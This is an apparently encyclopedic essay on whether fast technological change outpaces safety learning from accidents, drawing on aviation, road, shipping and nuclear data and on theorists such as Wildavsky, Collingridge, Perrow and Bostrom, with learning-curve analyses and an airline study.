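# Pace of technological change and learning safety by trial and error

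## How safety is learned from failures, and where speed comes in

Trial-and-error safety learning is the practice of making a technology safer by using it, observing its failures, finding their causes, and changing the design, the rules or the way people work. In commercial aviation, the best-known case, investigators examine the wreckage of a crash to find its cause, and manufacturers and airlines make changes to prevent a repeat. People in nuclear power, medicine, software and finance learn similarly from reactor incidents, drug reactions, outages and banking crises.

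The routine takes time, because somebody has to notice the failure, explain it, devise a remedy and get the remedy to everyone who needs it. If the technology changes enough in the meantime, the remedy will be for technology that is no longer built. Safety researchers have worried about this for decades, and the worry now extends to artificial intelligence. Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, went as far as to conclude that where hazards change frequently, responses to past accidents can no longer serve as the basis of risk management. Evidence can bear on this claim, but only once some terms are defined.

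### The learning cycle

Several published models describe learning from an incident as a series of steps. *Designing System Reforms* (Goode, Read and colleagues, 2016) summarises one that runs from reporting through analysis, decision and implementation to follow-up, and notes that in such models a failure at any step damages the end result. These models mostly describe an organisation that has already had an incident. For a whole technology, it helps to start earlier and finish later, which gives six steps: use, failure, detection, investigation, fix, and spread of the fix.

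Suppose a manufacturer sells a small twin-engine airliner, and the rubber seals in its fuel valves slowly harden in cold weather.

| Step | What happens | Date | Wait until the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The first aircraft enters service with the bad seal | March 2010 | 34 months |
| Failure | One engine stops in flight; the crew lands safely on the other, and mechanics replace the valve and log it as ordinary wear | January 2013 | 13 months |
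| Detection | Both engines stop on another aircraft, which crashes; someone finds the old log entry and sees the match | February 2014 | 22 months |
| Investigation | Investigators publish their finding that cold had hardened the seals | December 2015 | 9 months |
| Fix | The regulator approves a new seal and orders airlines to fit it | September 2016 | 24 months |
| Spread of the fix | The last aircraft in the fleet gets its new seal | September 2018 | |

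It takes 68 months to get from the first failure to a safe fleet in this story, even though nobody is especially lazy. The hazard had already been present for 34 months before that failure, without visible effect. The engine stoppage of January 2013 was a precursor, meaning a minor failure or near miss with the same cause as a later accident. If the mechanics had recognised it, the investigation could have begun 13 months earlier, before anyone had died.

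The dates are invented but plausible. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) says in *Aviation Accident* that it releases its final report about 18 to 24 months after an accident. It can issue safety recommendations at any point before then, and it stresses in *The Investigative Process* that the phases of an investigation overlap. So an investigator who finds a hardened seal in the third month can warn airlines that same month.

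Many investigations go worse than this. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that states had completed only 63% of the reports they owed on accidents between 2019 and 2023. Regional figures ranged from 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States to 19% in Africa. People outside an investigation can't learn from a report that is unfinished or unpublished. Strict deadlines may not solve this. *Closing investigations*, on English health care, argues that rigid timelines can push hospitals to close an investigation instead of learning from it.

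Fixes can also be delayed after the cause of a failure is clear. Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), drawing on work about American regulation, says that regulators typically need 6 to 10 years to develop adequate prescriptive rules. Industry can sometimes act sooner. In January 1997 Vice President Al Gore announced that Boeing had worked out a plan with government agencies to modify the rudders on hundreds of its 737s. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) expected many of the aircraft to be modified before the government could finish a rule requiring it. In other cases the delay remains. After the collision near Washington's Reagan National airport in January 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it would decide on any change to the airport's hourly arrivals only after an analysis in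 2027, The Air Current reported, although the NTSB had connected the arrival rate to congestion at the time of the crash.

The last step, carrying out the fix, is easy to forget once the fix is on paper. *Improving Safety Performance of Construction Workers through Learning from Incidents* notes that circulating a lesson on building sites does not always change what workers do, so somebody has to assign the actions, pay for them and check the results. Aviation has the same problem. In *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* (2026), ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, lists resolving already identified safety issues among the greatest weaknesses of national oversight.

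### Exposure and accident rate

To say whether any of this makes a technology safer, one needs a measure, and the number of accidents is a poor one. Exposure is the amount of use in which failures could occur: flights, reactor-years, prescriptions, software releases. The accident rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure. Turned round, this gives

number of accidents = accident rate × exposure

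and it follows that a falling rate and a rising number of accidents can coexist. All it takes is for exposure to grow by a larger factor than the rate shrinks. If traffic doubles, the rate has to halve just to keep the count where it was.

On American roads in the 1960s, deaths rose even as driving became safer per mile. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Motor Vehicle Safety Data* lists 36,399 deaths in 1960 and 52,627 in 1970, a rise of 45%. Over the same period, the distance driven each year rose 54%, from 719 billion miles to 1,110 billion. The death rate therefore fell from 5.1 to 4.7 per 100 million miles, although it was as high as 5.3 in 1965.

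People in aviation worried about the same arithmetic in the 1990s. The American accident rate had fallen steeply between 1950 and 1970, then stayed low but flat for two decades while traffic kept growing. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security repeated a Boeing projection that an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost weekly by 2015 unless the global accident rate fell. The rate did fall, and in 2025 ICAO counted four fatal accidents in about 38 million scheduled flights.

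Rates can also mislead, depending on the measure of exposure. American traffic deaths per mile fell by 91% between 1925 and 1997, yet PBS pointed out that deaths per 100,000 inhabitants were almost exactly the same in 1997 as in 1921. Both are true because Americans were driving about ten times as many miles by 1997 as in the mid-1920s, according to the CDC's *Motor-Vehicle Safety* (1999). Deaths per mile is the better measure for studying learning because it comes closer to how often things go wrong per opportunity, while deaths per inhabitant is better for measuring how much harm cars do to a population.

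Accident rates also depend on what counts as an accident. For 2025, ICAO reports 85 accidents and a rate of 2.2 per million departures, while IATA reports 51 and a rate of 1.32 per million flights. The two bodies include different operations, and IATA leaves out accidents with lesser damage. Fatal accidents fell from 10 to 4 in ICAO's count but rose from 7 to 8 in IATA's. With numbers this small, one year's change is weak evidence of a trend. Inflation can also broaden a definition that nobody has revised. IATA's damage threshold includes a fixed sum of one million dollars, unadjusted since 2005, so milder events now enter the count, and the true improvement is somewhat larger than the published one.

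Learning by trial and error also becomes harder as a field becomes safer. There are fewer failures to study, so people have to learn mostly from precursors to accidents. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reported that American analysts had turned to data from safe flights because there were too few crashes left to study.

### Feedback lag, change interval and carry-over

Feedback lag is the time from a failure, or from the start of a hazard, until a fix is in use across the field. In the invented example, the lag is 68 months from the first failure, which measures how quickly people reacted, and 102 months from the day the bad seal entered service, which measures how long passengers were at risk.

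The change interval is the time between one version of a technology and the next that differs enough to bring new hazards. Changes range from a new cabin colour, which does not start a new interval, to a new engine, which does, and many cases in between are debatable. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) gives a rough sense of how far these intervals have shrunk. It reports that a basic discovery once took about 30 years to become a commercial product, whereas by 2004 products reached the market in two to three years and might be obsolete in five.

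Suppose the manufacturer of the invented airliner brings out a successor after 15 years, in March 2025. The whole fleet has had the new seal since 2018, and the successor's designers have had more than six years to absorb the lesson. Now suppose instead that a new model comes out every four years. The second model arrives in March 2014, one month after the crash, before anyone knows the cause, so its designers cannot allow for it. The third arrives in March 2018, while airlines are still replacing seals on the first.

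How much harm this does depends on carry-over, the share of what people learned on one version that still holds for the next. If the second model has the same valve, the whole lesson still applies, but the hazard is also still there, and the fix now has to reach two fleets. If the second model has an electric valve with no rubber in it, the finding about hardened seals doesn't apply to it. The more general lessons, to test parts in the cold for longer and to read the mechanics' logs, still do. Leveson worries about cases of low carry-over, where a new technology replaces an old one and the lessons engineers built up over a very long time stop working. Carry-over is the hardest of these quantities to measure, because lessons do not come in equal units.

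A late fix can still be useful when designs change quickly, because old aircraft keep flying for decades alongside new ones. In software, the old version may disappear overnight, and its faults may disappear with it. The lag also varies within a field. Rasmussen observed that technology was changing much faster than the management of the firms using it, and that legislation and regulation lagged even further behind. An operator may have learned a lesson years before the regulations include it.

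### Three things that "fast" can mean

People who say that a technology is moving fast may mean many small changes, a large jump in design or scale, or the rapid spread of one design to many users. Each can easily happen without the others. A program with five hundred customers may change every week, a drug may reach ten million patients within a year of approval without changing at all, and a utility may order a single reactor several times larger than any before it.

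Frequent small changes mainly make failures harder to investigate. By the time a failure comes to light, users may be two versions ahead, and the cause may lie in the latest change, in one from last year, or in an unlucky combination. Each version also gets little use before the next replaces it, so its accident rate stays uncertain. But when two versions differ only slightly, there are few possible causes to check, and a firm that can release a change every week can release a repair just as quickly. So it is not obvious in advance whether frequent small changes help or harm.

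A large jump reduces carry-over, which disturbs the first step of the cycle because years of use no longer count as relevant experience. Leveson gives the example of high-pressure steam in the nineteenth century, which put strains on boilers that existing designs could not take and led to frequent, disastrous explosions. A jump can also stall investigation. Despite the many explosions, engineers did not understand how pressure built up or how corrosion weakened the metal until well after the middle of the century, and their safety devices did not work without that understanding.

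Jumps in scale can also make failures too damaging to learn from. Rasmussen distinguished hazards by how societies control them. For frequent small accidents at work, statistics are enough. For air crashes, hotel fires and train collisions, designers make improvements after each major accident. Reactor meltdowns must be so rare, and do so much damage, that designers have to rely on predictive models. A technology that grows enough can move from the second group to the third. It then becomes subject to the old dispute between trial and error and anticipation, which means predicting and preventing harms before use.

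The rapid spread of a technology affects both how soon a fault is detected and how long the fix takes to reach every unit. Suppose that the bad seal causes one failure in every 500,000 flights and that each aircraft makes 1,500 flights a year. A fleet of 200 will have a failure about every 20 months, and a fleet of 2,000 about every two months. The larger fleet has the advantage of revealing the fault much sooner. But if it then takes the same 68 months to put things right, the small fleet will have three or four failures in that time and the large one about 34. With ten times as many valves to replace, the larger fleet could well take longer. A widely shared design also allows common-cause failure, in which one fault disables many units at once. In that case the first failure may do most of the damage, with no smaller failures beforehand to learn from.

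### The question in testable form

Does safety get worse, or improve more slowly, when the change interval is shorter than the feedback lag? "Safety" here means the accident rate per stated unit of exposure. A worsening rate would show up in the record of a single field, but showing that safety improved more slowly requires comparing it with a period or field in which technology changed more slowly, or with an estimate of what would otherwise have happened. A field would count against the worry if its versions replaced each other well within the feedback lag and its accident rate still fell as fast as that of comparable fields that changed more slowly.

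The evidence comes from theory, accident statistics, learning curves that relate accident rates to accumulated exposure, calculations of how much use a new version needs, crash investigations, crisis inquiries, industrial histories, natural experiments, surveys and code data. Statistics can show that accident rates and the pace of change moved together, but seldom why. An investigation can trace how one accident happened, but it reveals little about the accidents that fast change prevented. Natural experiments come closest to isolating the effect of speed, though each covers only one industry and one kind of "fast".

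## Theories for and against learning by trial and error

*Searching for Safety* (1988), by the Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, is the best-known defence of trial and error as a route to safety. Wildavsky thought governments made people less safe by trying to prevent every harm in advance, and he wanted more people to run more experiments, faster. Other writers agreed that people learn from errors, but described technologies with which people learn too late or cannot learn at all. Their theories help predict where fast change is likely to do damage.

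### Wildavsky's case

Wildavsky opposed a rule he called "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything new unless it is guaranteed to do no harm. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* dated four days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, he objected that people can never do anything new if they must first know how it will turn out. He wrote that the steam engine would not have passed such a test. He was surely right about the steam engine, given the boiler explosions Leveson describes, but those explosions also show how slowly people can learn from errors.

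*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a long review by Short (1990), sets out the book's three premises. The first, which Wildavsky called the principle of uncertainty, is that nobody can be sure in advance which suspected dangers are real. Many will turn out to be mild or imaginary after society has spent money and attention guarding against them. In Social Thought's interview *Aaron Wildavsky*, he said he had asked around and searched the literature for important developments that anyone had predicted in his lifetime, and had found none. He gave nuclear warfare as an example of an unpredicted development, although H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914.

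Aaron Wildavsky's "axiom of connectedness" is that safety and harm come from the same things, so nobody can ban the harm and keep the safety. One of his examples is drinking water. Waterworks add chlorine to kill germs, and the chlorine forms chloroform, a weak carcinogen. Typhoid, which spreads through dirty water, killed 26.7 in every 100,000 Americans a year in 1900–04 and 0.1 in 1950, according to an article he wrote with Adam Wildavsky at Econlib, an online economics library. The article's estimate of the toll from chlorinated tap water is 0.01 per 100,000, on the pessimistic assumption that no dose is safe. Chlorine didn't cause the whole fall in typhoid, since cities also built sewers and filtered their water. But even a tenth of the fall would be over 250 times the estimated toll from the chloroform.

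Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice" is that a system stays safe only if its parts take risks. Many firms fail trying new things, and other firms copy the survivors. If governments shield every part from failure, the system loses its ability to adapt. Wildavsky found a parallel in the work of the ecologist C. S. Holling. According to the essay *Carrying the Fire*, Holling found that populations in mild, steady environments were worse at absorbing extreme weather than populations used to disturbance.

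Wildavsky concluded from these premises that societies should mostly prefer resilience, the capacity to cope with unforeseen dangers and recover from them. Banning a drug until its maker has proved it safe is an example of anticipation, while a drug industry that can quickly develop treatments for a new disease is an example of resilience. AIDS impressed him because nobody could have prepared a remedy in advance, but a lively biotechnology industry already existed. He therefore counted general wealth and knowledge as safety measures, and thought that regulations that use them up do some harm to health.

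Wildavsky also thought that speed helped. Short quotes him linking resilience with "rapidly moving" trial and error, and anticipation with slow, central regulation. According to the 1979 letter, first models are rarely reliable, users expose the faults, and later generations benefit from what earlier ones went through. With fewer trials, more errors stay uncorrected. This reasoning works if lessons reach the designers of the next generation in time (a short feedback lag) and still apply to what they are designing (high carry-over). Wildavsky assumed both conditions without arguing for them.

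Although he championed trial and error, he supported anticipating a danger when people could predict it well and knew what to do about it, as with many public-health measures. If they had only the prediction or only the remedy, he still wanted more resilience and less anticipation, because a badly aimed remedy can do more harm than the danger. In the letter, he favored guarding in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils. He added that he would want to limit nuclear power if it threatened to dominate the energy industry, because a country with several sources of energy can switch when one fails.

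### His critics and the precautionary principle

Short accepted much of this, including the claim that people gain a lot of vital knowledge only through use. But he disputed Wildavsky's argument that, because society keeps getting safer even as new hazards arrive, new technologies must bring more safety than danger. Short replied that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered, and that governments' monitoring of public health helped to lower death rates. Anticipation and trial and error both went on throughout the period, so a long rise in life expectancy cannot show which of them was responsible.

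Short's other main complaint was about fairness. A review at FEE, the Foundation for Economic Education, describes Wildavsky's "jogger's dilemma", in which a person is more likely to die during an hour of running than during an hour of rest, yet people who run tend to live longer. The jogger takes the risk and gets the benefit, but when a firm tries out a new chemical, its neighbours may take the risk while its customers get the benefit. Wildavsky added up harms and benefits across society and, as he admitted, gave little weight to who received them.

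In the Cato Institute's review of Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety*, Martin Katzman said he had no major disagreement but doubted that more wealth always brings better health. He pointed out that Utah was poorer than Nevada but its people lived much longer. He also thought that anticipation works for familiar technologies but is difficult, if not impossible, for unfamiliar ones. Wildavsky had written that people can anticipate risks only from experience or from theory, and fast change leaves them short of experience. So someone who decides that a technology is changing too quickly for trial and error can't assume that prediction will work any better.

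The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to write anticipation into law. San Francisco's 2003 version bars the city from citing a lack of full scientific certainty as sufficient reason to postpone protective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The Econlib article objects that supporters of such rules assume the protective measures do no harm to health. (Aaron Wildavsky died in 1993, so he didn't write this passage.) The criticism is fair when regulators never compare the harm a measure does with the harm it prevents. San Francisco's wording is milder than "trial without error", since it doesn't require anyone to prove a product harmless. Stirling (2016) defends precaution more broadly, attributing much of the general criticism to the influence of powerful interests on regulation. He proposes combining precautionary appraisal with ordinary risk assessment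 wherever risk assessment still works.

### Errors found too late to correct

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described the "dilemma of control". When a technology is young, people can easily change it, but they can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms appear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. In 1908 manufacturers could have altered almost anything about it, but nobody could foresee the problems with air pollution or leaded petrol. When those problems became clear, whole cities already depended on cars.

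David Collingridge had as little faith in forecasting as Wildavsky. He advised people to make decisions that they could cheaply reverse or correct if those decisions proved wrong. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, connect his work with incrementalism, the policy of taking many small steps instead of a few big ones. Wildavsky expected people to correct errors once they discovered them, but Collingridge thought they often wouldn't, because firms and customers would already have adapted to the technology, and a firm that gave it up alone would lose out to its rivals.

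*The Management of Scale* (1992) names four features that make a technology hard to correct: large units, long lead times, high capital cost and dependence on special infrastructure. When units are large and expensive, there are fewer trials, and owners can't afford to abandon a bad unit. Special infrastructure is useless for anything else, so giving up the technology means writing off the infrastructure too. Long lead times allow more units to be ordered before a fault is found. Suppose a utility orders two power plants a year, each plant takes eight years to build, and a design fault shows up in the fourth year of operation. The utility will have ordered about 24 plants before anyone sees the fault. If each plant took one year to build, it would have ordered about ten.

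Buyers of nuclear reactors, one of his examples, can easily commit to many plants before learning from the first, even though each takes eight years to build and few people would call the technology fast-moving. The number of units people have committed to before they learn their first lesson may therefore be a better measure of whether a technology is moving too fast to learn from than the number of new models per decade.

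Heavy equipment, such as a power plant, can also make control easier, in part because inspectors know where to find it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, reports that risk management has tended to work better where people can build precautions into capital stock and bureaucratic routines, and worse for technologies with diffuse and weakly defined capabilities.

### Accidents that never repeat exactly

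Learning from an accident also requires that something like it could happen again. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed his theory after the Three Mile Island accident, argued that in some systems the dangerous accidents are one-off combinations of small failures. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he sorted systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't readily see. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads before anyone has time to step in.

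Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* charts industries by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. Nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft are both complex and tightly coupled, while dams are tightly coupled but simple. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, so plenty goes wrong in unexpected ways, but there is usually time to fix it. Perrow called an accident "normal" if it follows from the nature of the system, even though it may be rare.

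Learning might stall because a complex system can fail in so many ways. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible sets of three. If one set of three causes an accident and engineers make sure that it can't recur, they have dealt with only one of those sets. If they do so by adding ten safety devices, the number of sets rises to 215,820. This count greatly exaggerates the problem, because most combinations are harmless and a good safety device blocks many dangerous ones at once. But Perrow thought that added safeguards could create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

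According to AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), the strong version of the theory is that a major accident in such systems becomes more probable over time whatever people do to increase safety. Aviation is hard to reconcile with this version, because Perrow put aircraft in the same corner of his chart as nuclear plants, yet it is the standard example of an industry that learned from its accidents. One explanation is that many crashes have simpler causes, such as a single part that fails in the same way on many aircraft, and those are the crashes investigators can prevent. The theory is hard to refute with statistics because it doesn't predict how often normal accidents will happen.

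Perrow did allow for learning. He thought many production processes had probably started out complex and tightly coupled, and that people had made them simpler and more loosely coupled with experience. Air traffic control seemed to him to be an example. If so, fast change could do harm that is largely unrelated to any particular accident, because engineers who replace a system every few years may never have one long enough to simplify it.

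### Caution first, then learning

Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite several close calls. It was a timely question. The book first came out in 1986, which, as Lowrance, in *And Grappling With Its Risks*, reminded his readers, was also the year of Chernobyl and the *Challenger* disaster. Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse wondered whether Americans had simply been lucky. They concluded that regulators had also worked out, piecemeal, a more careful form of trial and error, with these strategies:

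- Start with strict precautions, and assume that some will fail, so that there is also something to contain the damage.
- Test for the suspected danger on purpose, without waiting for an accident to reveal it.
- Monitor the technology in use and investigate what goes wrong.
- Study the worst suspected hazards first, since nobody can study them all.
- Tighten or relax the precautions as knowledge improves.

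Genetic engineering in the 1970s is good evidence for starting with strict rules and relaxing them later. Biologists first worked under strict containment, in some experiments with bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They relaxed the rules after tests and experience suggested that the danger was smaller than they had feared. The other evidence is weaker. A few decades without a catastrophe could also mean that catastrophes are rare and regulation made no difference. Such strategies also take time, and a regulator can only start strictly and relax later if the technology hasn't already reached everybody.

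*Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) proposes that agencies gain time to learn about the dangers of a risky new technology by imposing a temporary moratorium and organising experiments before they write permanent rules. The article applies the idea to fracking, e-cigarettes and autonomous vehicles. It argues, much as Collingridge did, that by the time an agency has the evidence to justify regulation, the industry has the political strength to resist it. Wildavsky would have replied that experiments reveal only the harms somebody thought to test for, and that a moratorium prevents the ordinary use through which people discover the others. A moratorium on wide sale that still allowed small-scale use would partly answer his objection.

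### Organisations that cannot afford the first error

Some organisations have to run dangerous technology every day and cannot rely on serious accidents to learn. Karlene Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began research at Berkeley on such organisations in the mid-1980s, and that Karl Weick soon joined them. They studied air traffic control, electric utilities and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, where the first big mistake might leave no chance of another trial, and called them high-reliability organisations.

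These organisations still learn from errors, but from small or imaginary ones. La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991) described people who look for minor failures before they can grow, and who study near misses as seriously as others study accidents. Weick (1987) suggested that imagination, simulation and the stories colleagues tell each other can replace trial and error when errors are too harmful. He also thought an organisation needs people as varied as the problems its technology can produce. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary of *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019), he recommended better communication and delegating responsibility to achieve this.

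Aircraft carriers suggest that safety lessons can survive rapid turnover in the crew, but they are weaker evidence that lessons can survive a new product every year. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts found that carriers performed very well with young and largely inexperienced crews, even though half of the officers left each year and the working environment had to be rebuilt from scratch about every eighteen months. But it was mainly the people who changed. The Navy had been landing aircraft on ships for over sixty years, with many crashes to learn from, and could teach each new crew what earlier crews had found out. Such training doesn't ensure that old lessons apply to a new machine.

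The evidence is also limited because the researchers chose organisations that were doing better than expected. Without similar organisations that did badly, it is hard to know which habits made the difference. Simulation has the weakness that Wildavsky saw in all anticipation, since people can use a simulator to rehearse only the failures that somebody has thought to program into it. Near misses are better in this respect because they can involve failures that nobody anticipated.

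### Errors with no second trial

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the usual approach of waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it cannot work for existential risks. He defined these as risks that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He observed that people's attitudes to risk come from long experience with dangers such as wild animals, epidemics, car accidents and world wars. Enough people survived these to learn from them, but nobody would get a second attempt after an existential disaster. People on several sides of the debate about AI now rely on versions of this argument.

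The arithmetic of repeated trials supports his argument. Suppose each trial of a technology has a one in a thousand chance of destroying humanity. The chance of disaster within a thousand trials is about 63%. Those trials would take a century at ten a year, but only ten years at a hundred a year. With ordinary hazards, people learn more with each trial, so the risk per trial should fall. But the risk stays the same here because survivors learn little from each success.

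Wildavsky would probably have answered that people can imagine endlessly more evils than have occurred, and that a society that guards against all of them will have no resources left for one it didn't imagine. He argued similarly that even critics of genetically engineered organisms agreed disaster was unlikely, while the benefits were large and near, and he thought it foolish to refuse them. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies makes a related reply to the idea of existential risk, arguing that humanity is neither powerful enough to annihilate itself nor too weak to recover from its technological mistakes.

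This reply doesn't work for disasters that leave no survivors, because resilience depends on people being left to use their wealth and knowledge. The rule of sacrifice doesn't help either, because it allows parts to fail for the sake of the whole, and here the whole is at stake. Wildavsky also can't appeal to humanity's good record so far, since only people whose societies had survived could be there to consult it. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already conceded that when the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

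His question about which imagined catastrophes to take seriously is still a good one, and Bostrom's argument doesn't answer it. Bostrom may also have been too quick to rule out learning. A disaster that allows no second trial might have survivable precursors that people could learn from, as carrier crews do. But nobody can count on getting such warnings or recognising them in time.

### Four conditions for learning

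These authors disagree, but they imply much the same conditions for trial and error to work. Trials should be small, errors visible, feedback quick and harm reversible. Fast change can weaken each condition, and one can look for evidence of each in an industry's history.

| Condition | How fast change can weaken it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Small trials | Many people adopt a version before anyone has used it for long | Units in use or on order when the first serious failure occurred |
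| Visible errors | So much has changed that investigators can't tell which change was to blame | The share of failures that people noticed and traced to a cause |
| Quick feedback | Designers finish the next version before the lesson reaches them | The feedback lag compared with the change interval |
| Reversible harm | Users come to depend on the technology before its harms appear | Whether victims recovered, and whether anyone could withdraw or repair the technology |

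All four are matters of degree, and people can sometimes make up for a weakness in one with strength in another. Slow feedback on a drug does limited damage while only a few hundred volunteers take it. A fault that reaches a million computers overnight may be tolerable if the manufacturer can undo it quickly. Irreversible harm is the hardest to make up for. Keeping a trial small limits the harm, but quick feedback cannot undo the harm from a large one.

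## Accident rates plotted against accumulated experience

Products generally get cheaper to make as a manufacturer makes more of them. On the standard learning curve, each doubling of total output cuts the cost of a unit by a fixed percentage. If the cut is 20% and a shipyard's hundredth ship costs $10 million, its two-hundredth will cost $8 million and its four-hundredth $6.4 million. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reports that researchers have found such curves in shipbuilding, car manufacturing and other industries.

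If people also learn to avoid accidents as they use a technology, the accident rate should fall along a similar curve, with accumulated exposure in place of output. American airlines seem to fit this pattern. Alaska Airlines' rate fell from 95.5 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 to 3.3 in 1981–86. But Delta's rate was 10.9 in 1957–60 and still 11.6 in 1971–75, before it dropped to 1.6 in the early 1980s. Delta gained experience throughout, so experience alone can't explain when its rate fell.

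### Two formulas

The production curve becomes an accident curve if one writes

h(N) = h₁ × N^(−b)

where N is the accumulated experience (flights, for example), h(N) is the accident rate at that point, h₁ is the rate after the first unit of experience, and b sets how steeply the rate falls. Each doubling of N multiplies the rate by 2^(−b), so b = 0.32 gives a cut of about 20% per doubling. The engineer J. T. Duane found this kind of relation in the average time between failures of aircraft equipment.

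On this curve, progress slows over the years even if people keep learning. A fleet that flies a million hours a year takes one year to double its first million hours, but ten years to double its first ten million. The flat American accident rate of the 1970s and 1980s therefore does not prove that airlines had stopped learning.

Romney Duffey, of Atomic Energy of Canada, and John Saull, of the International Federation of Airworthiness, prefer an exponential curve:

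h(N) = h_min + (h_0 − h_min) × exp(−kN)

Here h_0 is the accident rate at the start, h_min is the lowest rate that people can reach, and k is the speed of learning. As experience N grows, exp(−kN) shrinks from 1 towards 0, so the accident rate falls from h_0 towards a floor of h_min, whereas the power-law curve has no floor. The gap between the current rate and h_min halves every time N grows by 0.69/k.

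### The claim of a universal curve

Duffey and Saull start from the single assumption that people make fewer mistakes as they gain experience, which they call the learning hypothesis. They claim that the resulting curve holds for any technology that people operate. *Learning Curves in Control Rooms* (Duffey and Saull, 2006) applied it to mistakes by nuclear plant operators, and *Managing and Predicting Maritime and Offshore Risk* (Duffey and Saull, 2009) fitted it to accidents at sea. The last column below follows from their fitted values of k.

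| Data | Rate at the start | Floor | Experience that halves the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per vessel per year, British merchant and fishing vessels, 1994–2004 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 5,300 ship-years |
| Losses per ship-year, sample of ships lost in the United States, 1800–1971 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 148 ship-years |
| Losses per 1,000 ship-years, ships over 500 tonnes worldwide, 1972–1998 | 7.95 | 0.95 | 416,000 ship-years |
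| Oil spills per million tonnes shipped, United States, 1973–2000 | 0.42 | 0.018 | 15 billion tonnes |

The curves follow the points fairly well, but the British one combines two kinds of ship. There were about 1,000 merchant ships and 10,000 fishing boats, so over the eleven years the merchant fleet accumulated about 11,000 ship-years and the fishing fleet about ten times as many. Everything on the curve beyond 11,000 ship-years therefore comes from fishing boats, which had a lower accident rate to begin with. Much of the apparent learning is this difference between merchant ships and fishing boats rather than an effect of experience.

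The American sample has a different flaw. It consists of 510 ships that all sank, after an average of 23 years afloat. Without data on the ships that stayed afloat, one can't work out how likely a ship was to sink. Duffey and Saull acknowledge that the curve doesn't show how long the average ship lasted. When they plotted the losses by calendar year instead of accumulated experience, they got a hump centred on 1900.

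The formula is also flexible enough to fit many falling series, because the analyst can choose all three constants. The two sets of ship losses need values of k that differ by a factor of almost 3,000. Duffey and Saull relate this difference to how much of the world's shipping each set covers, but a curve that needs a new k for every data set can't predict how quickly the next technology will become safer. It is also unclear what would count against the theory. If a rate stops falling, Duffey and Saull suggest that it may have reached the floor or that people have failed to keep up a learning environment. If it rises, they call this forgetting.

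They were especially struck by the floor of 0.05 accidents per vessel per year, or about one accident in 175,000 hours, because they put the best rates in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry at one in 100,000 to 200,000 hours. But the comparison depends on whether one counts ship-hours or crew-hours. For a ship with a crew of twenty, one accident in 175,000 ship-hours is one in 3.5 million crew-hours. Definitions of an accident also differ between industries, and even within aviation, as the ICAO and IATA figures show.

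Another problem with most of these fits is that accumulated experience rises over time, so any other steady improvement between 1973 and 2000 would make oil spills fall along much the same curve. From 1990, for instance, American law required double hulls on new tankers. Double hulls could count as learning, since they were partly a response to earlier spills, but the curve doesn't show how much of the decline came from them rather than from better seamanship or radar.

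In their work on control rooms, Duffey and Saull expect the error rate to follow the curve "unless dramatic technology shifts occur". This limit matters more here than any of the flaws above, because even if Duffey and Saull are right, the curve describes the case in which the technology stays much the same.

### Airlines with varied accidents

Comparing companies that use similar technology in the same years avoids some of these difficulties. Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan collected data on 1,346 accidents and incidents (events that put safety at risk but fall short of accidents) at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997, and sorted the causes into 23 categories. They then examined how an airline's rate of accidents and incidents depended on what had gone wrong there in the previous three years, allowing for its size, age, profitability and other differences.

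Airlines that had experienced more events had slightly lower rates afterwards, but the variety of causes mattered much more than the number of events. A typical difference in variety (one standard deviation) was associated with about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures, against an average of 4.1. A typical difference in the number of past events was associated with only about 0.2 fewer, and this effect was no longer statistically clear once the calculation included variety across events.

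An airline executive gave the researchers an example of how variety might help. Within a year, the airline had one accident because a pilot took off without de-icing, and another because mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. Investigating both accidents, which looked unrelated, led the airline to see that it pressured its staff too much to depart on time. If either accident had happened twice instead, the airline might have blamed the pilot or the mechanics and stopped investigating. The lesson about hurrying also has high carry-over, since it would apply to any aircraft the airline bought later.

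Haunschild and Sullivan found much less evidence of the simplest kind of learning, in which an airline has an accident of one type and then has fewer of that type. This happened only with accidents with a single cause. Combinations of two or three causes did not become rarer after an airline had experienced them, much as one would expect from Perrow's theory that complex accidents don't repeat exactly.

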